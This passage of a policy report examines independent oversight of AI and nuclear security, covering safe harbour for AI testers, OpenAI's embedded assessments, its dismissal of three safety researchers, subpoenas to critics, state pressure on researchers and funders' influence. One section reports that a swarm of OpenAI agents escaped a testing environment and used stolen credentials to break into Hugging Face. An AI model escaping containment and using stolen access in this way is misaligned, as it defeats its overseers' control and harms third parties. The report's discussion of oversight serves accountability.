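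Legal protection matters most to people who test AI models without the developer's help. They may have to break the terms of use to find out whether a safeguard works, and the developer could close their accounts or sue them for doing so. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which developers would promise not to punish good-faith research that follows rules on disclosing flaws. The US Justice Department had already told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith research on computer security.

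A researcher testing whether an AI model can produce nuclear weapon-design data would need a written agreement with the US government as well as a promise from the developer, and would probably have to do the work in a secure facility. If the model did produce real design data, the government could treat the answer as secret from the moment it appeared.

### OpenAI's dismissals and its new access scheme

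OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered abilities including deception, planning laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity. But to investigate an incident, outsiders also need access to the company's records and staff.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company brought in METR, a non-profit, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In a letter the next month, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any request from METR or Redwood Research, another non-profit. A senator can attract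 more attention to such questions than METR can, but a letter does not force a company to answer.

By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

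The three then published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied the next morning that its investigation was thorough and the policies were clear. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

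The researchers disagree. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

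Both sides could be partly right. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and he may still have shared something that company policy did not allow. Outsiders cannot judge this because OpenAI has not said what he shared or which rule it broke. The company may have good reasons for withholding these details, since explaining the breach could mean revealing the information again.

The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage staff from disagreeing openly on safety. This could happen even if the dismissals were justified. An employee who does not know what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible. Developers could reduce the problem by giving staff and assessors the same written list of what they may discuss, and naming someone who can settle doubtful cases quickly.

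OpenAI has since expanded outside access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess the company's safety work from the inside. The protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Not all of the assessors are civil society groups, since Goodfire is a for-profit start-up. Including METR counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted to shut it out, but a company trying to repair its reputation might have made the same choice.

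Many safety researchers told NPR that the scheme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The AI commentator Mowshowitz agreed that it did not meet this pledge, though he praised the choice of assessors (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He thought it plausible that the scheme met a separate commitment OpenAI had made to the White House.

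A narrow agreement can still be useful if outsiders know its terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out in advance what its staff would examine during six weeks at the company, what they expected to publish and what conditions they would work under. Outsiders can therefore tell if an expected report never appears.

OpenAI also wants assessors to give developers time to fix problems before publication, one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for instructions that would let someone defeat a safeguard, but less sense for a finding that the company has overstated its models' safety, because publishing that early would mainly hurt the company's reputation. Contracts could set a fixed deadline for technical flaws and a much shorter one for overall conclusions.

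### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Companies can also put pressure on groups that have no access to lose. In 2025 Encode, a non-profit with three full-time staff, was promoting SB 53, a Californian bill on AI transparency and whistleblower protection. It also filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI over the company's plan to restructure. In early August OpenAI served two subpoenas for documents, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). NBC News counted at least seven non-profit critics that had received subpoenas (*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025).

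OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was working with a competitor. He described subpoenas as routine once an organisation has joined a legal dispute, and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with the bill. Calvin also accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

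Kwon published the list of requests, and Mowshowitz reproduces it in *OpenAI #15* with sharply critical comments. Several of the nine requests fit Kwon's explanation, such as the one about any donations from Musk. Others are much broader, covering all of Encode's funding sources, all its documents on SB 53 and all its documents on OpenAI's governance. Kwon replied that such broad wording is standard and that lawyers then negotiate to narrow it. That reasonably describes how litigation works, but it does not explain why a dispute over OpenAI's structure required documents about a bill.

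The Midas Project, another small critic, received a similar subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the group had no part in Musk's case, but Kwon said it had campaigned in support of Musk's position. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, publicly said of the tactics, "this doesn't seem great". He also said OpenAI had real reason to fear Musk.

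The subpoenas could do harm whatever OpenAI intended. A group with three employees has to find a lawyer and search its files before anyone narrows the request. Calvin and Johnston also said that OpenAI had asked for their communications with its former employees. Watchdogs such as POGO depend on promising insiders confidentiality, which they cannot safely do if a company can later demand their messages. Calvin objected to the demand for his private communications and did not hand them over, which suggests that a group with good legal advice can resist. A shared legal defence fund would give smaller groups the same option. Laws against lawsuits meant to intimidate may help less, because they mainly protect defendants, and OpenAI was not suing these groups.

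### Pressure in less open states

In Russia, researchers have faced prison. Aleksandr Nikitin, a retired naval officer, helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write a report on radioactive waste from Russia's Northern Fleet. The security service arrested him for treason in 1996. He said he had used public sources, and a court acquitted him in December 1999. Igor Sutyagin, an arms control researcher in Moscow, also said he had used only open sources, but he received a 15-year sentence in 2004 and left prison in a spy exchange in 2010. In 2023 Russia declared Bellona an "undesirable" organisation, which made working with the group dangerous for Russians.

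Other governments control groups through registration and money. Since 2017, foreign non-profits have had to find an official sponsor and register with the police to have an office in mainland China. In 2024 India's government cancelled the licence that allowed the Centre for Policy Research, a leading think tank, to receive foreign money. The government said the centre had broken the rules, which the centre denied.

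CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, warns in *AI and Civil Society* that AI-powered surveillance and censorship are making such pressure worse. It recommends training in digital security, more legal protection and more money for technical expertise. These recommendations are sensible, but they cannot protect a researcher from a government that treats public information as secret.

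Bunn and Roth think groups in non-democracies may have to work more closely with the government and criticise it more gently. Such groups can still pass on ideas and run training, as they have in China. But a foreign partner that publishes harsh findings under both organisations' names could endanger its local colleagues. The local partner should decide whether to be named, even if the report then looks less international.

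### What governments, foundations and companies pay for

Governments have the most money for security research, but they also run or regulate much of what civil society groups may want to criticise. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, examined the 50 leading US foreign policy think tanks in January 2025. It found that the US government had given them at least $1.49 billion over about five years, nearly all of it to RAND. Foreign governments had given more than $110 million, and large military contractors more than $34 million. The true totals are probably higher because many think tanks report donations only in broad ranges or do not name their donors.

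Government money can also disappear suddenly. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that Congress had founded and partly funded, to shrink to the minimum required by law. It lost most of its staff within weeks.

Foundations seldom have a direct stake in a reactor or an AI model, so they can more easily pay for criticism. But few of them fund work in the nuclear field. Bunn and Roth recall that MacArthur and another US foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, promised groups up to $25 million during the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit, and that this opportunity had ended by 2020. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated in 2023 that philanthropic funding for nuclear security would fall from about $47 million a year to about $32 million after MacArthur left.

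Foundations now have much more money for AI. In October 2025 MacArthur and nine other foundations announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve people. Little of this money may reach nuclear or biological security, because the plan also covers education, work, culture and democracy. But a nuclear group may be tempted to add AI to its next proposal whether or not AI is the most urgent problem at the sites it studies.

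Industry funders understand the technology and often provide access along with money, but they also have the clearest financial interest in the findings. The OpenAI Foundation could make money from the AI industry far more important to non-profits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation shares all but one board member with the company. It does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year, unlike US private foundations, which must generally pay out about 5%. At that rate, it would pay out $6.5 billion a year, about 200 times the $32 million for nuclear security. Even small grants from the foundation could make non-profits reluctant to criticise OpenAI.

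In a 2022 article, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas looked for this kind of reluctance in nuclear policy by reviewing the funding of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewing analysts and grant managers. They found widespread conflicts of interest, and some interviewees said they censored themselves. These admissions are useful evidence because people seldom gain by making them. However, the interviews do not show how often funding changed a conclusion, and funders may simply choose analysts who already agree with them. Pelopidas's research programme refuses money from organisations with a stake in nuclear weapons, and presents this as a strength.

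Medicine has better measurements of sponsors' influence. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The industry studies did not look worse on most standard checks of quality, so sponsors may exert their influence through the choice of what to compare or the wording of the conclusion. Nobody has made a comparable study of workshops on AI and nuclear security, and there may be too few workshops to study in this way.

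### The VCDNP's two funders

The VCDNP has held similar meetings with money from two quite different sources. Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, paid for the workshops on the supply chain and on AI in nuclear plants, and the Frontier Model Forum paid for the project on the misuse of frontier models.

A funder can influence which questions a group studies. Leaving installed AI out of the Forum's project kept the project focused, but also spared AI developers a discussion of their products' faults. However, the VCDNP was already studying installed AI with Canadian money, so it had little reason to cover the topic twice.

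Funders can also affect who attends. AI developers came to the meetings that their industry body, the Forum, paid for, but they do not appear in the published accounts of the Canadian-funded ones. The Forum probably benefited the meetings by bringing in people whom the VCDNP could not have attracted alone, but it may also have helped to choose who could speak for AI developers.

A funder's influence over wording is the hardest kind to detect. The Forum's project reached a conclusion about responsibility that suits AI companies, and the Canadian-funded supply-chain workshop reached one that suits governments, which would have had to negotiate any new treaty. There are good arguments for both conclusions, so the match with the funders' interests is weak evidence of bias. The Forum's project also recommended safeguards that its funder's members would have to build.

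Case Lackner and Kara describe their report as independent research that presents their own views. Readers therefore know who is responsible for the conclusions, but not who chose the questions, since the VCDNP and the Forum ran the meetings together. The VCDNP could add a short note to each report on who proposed the questions and the guests, whether the funder saw a draft, and what changed afterwards. The funding contract should guarantee the right to publish. When AI developers pay for a project, the VCDNP could also ask a reviewer from a plant operator to write a one-page response, and when the nuclear side pays, it could ask a reviewer from an AI developer.

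Funding from several sources helps only if the funders want different things. Five AI companies paying into one fund would still share an interest in light regulation. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) could best test its conclusion about dividing responsibility by using Canadian funding to put the same question to a second group of experts. If they also assigned the larger share of responsibility to the nuclear side, the original conclusion would be much more convincing.

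### Expertise, disagreement and costs

Bunn and Roth concede that governments and industry are sometimes right to suspect that outside groups lack technical understanding. One badly mistaken report can make a plant manager less willing to read the next, even if a different group wrote it. A small organisation without an engineer can reduce this risk by paying a retired one to check its draft.

Civil society groups also contradict each other, which makes it hard for officials to work with them. For example, the National Academies recommended that the US government pursue two methods for dealing with surplus weapons plutonium, turning it into reactor fuel and mixing it with radioactive waste for disposal. Many other groups strongly opposed the fuel programme because of its cost and security risks, and later helped to end it.

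Bunn and Roth see the Fissile Materials Working Group, a coalition of civil society groups, as a first step towards speaking with one voice. A coalition is convenient for officials, but it has to drop proposals that some members dislike, and those may include the best ones. It would be more useful for groups to publish a short joint paper stating where they agree and what evidence would settle their disagreements.

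Groups do not pay for what they recommend, so they can easily ask for too much. A nuclear plant with a fixed security budget might have to cut guard training to buy the cameras a watchdog demanded. Groups could address this by estimating the cost of each proposal and naming what they would cut to pay for it. Operators are biased toward spending too little, since they pay for security but would not bear all the losses from a major release of radiation.

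The United States dominates this work. Bunn and Roth attribute this to a government that sometimes changes policy in response to public criticism, to the country publishing more about nuclear security than any other, and to its much larger foundations. Even there, very few experts outside government and industry follow nuclear security closely. Losing one or two funders or a handful of people could therefore leave no outside experts to notice a change like the NRC's decision to let plants run their own mock attacks.

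Bunn and Roth want experienced groups to train new ones abroad. In countries without such groups, they suggest that staff at national training centres for nuclear security could partly fill the role. Many governments have set up these centres, and the staff know their own country's system and meet foreign colleagues. They could push for improvements from inside and teach local civil society groups. They usually know more than outsiders, but as government employees they would find it harder to criticise publicly when their advice failed.

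### Whether outsiders can make security worse

Some nuclear organisations would prefer outsiders to stay away altogether. Protests can reveal secrets or distract guards, and Bunn and Roth add that demonstrators may surround a transport on the road or form a crowd in which an attacker could hide.

The case against quieter kinds of involvement is stronger than many groups admit. An attacker needs to find only one weakness in a plant's security. Each fact that a watchdog publishes may be harmless alone, but an AI model can now combine it with thousands of others. Publication is also permanent, and the weaknesses it reveals at a guarded site can take years to repair. Giving outsiders access to a plant's security plans or an AI company's internal systems gives spies more people to bribe or hack. Finally, managers who expect outsiders to read their reports may stop writing problems down.

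Secrecy also hides weaknesses from people who would fix them. The NRC's staff tried to end the mock attacks on US nuclear plants in 1998 even though the attackers often won. The peace activists who broke into the Y-12 weapons plant in 2012 exposed failures that its managers had not corrected. Rewarding the activists would be a mistake, because it would encourage more break-ins, and guards cannot always tell a protester from a terrorist. Still, Bunn and Roth suggest that one could argue for rewarding them instead of jailing them, since they let the government fix the weaknesses before a more dangerous intruder found them. A government could get the same benefit more safely by hiring independent teams to attempt break-ins and publishing how often they succeed.

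The British Nuclear Fuels dialogue is a better model than Y-12. Its members found a flaw in the security exercises without seeing the most sensitive information. Bunn and Roth cite the dialogue as evidence that operators can benefit from sharing some security information with critics, but the dialogue does not show that sharing more would have been safe.

None of the cases considered here involved an attacker who used a civil society group's work. This is only weak reassurance, because attacks on nuclear sites are so rare that there would probably be no such case even if publication had raised the risk. The argument for secrecy is strongest for details of unrepaired weaknesses and for the routes and timing of shipments. It is much weaker for rules, budgets and the overall results of exercises, which help the public judge a regulator but do little to help an attacker.

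Groups should also review what they have already published, because a report that was safe in 2005 may not be safe now that attackers can use AI. A group cannot recall copies that others have saved, but it can warn the site's operator about anything that now looks dangerous.
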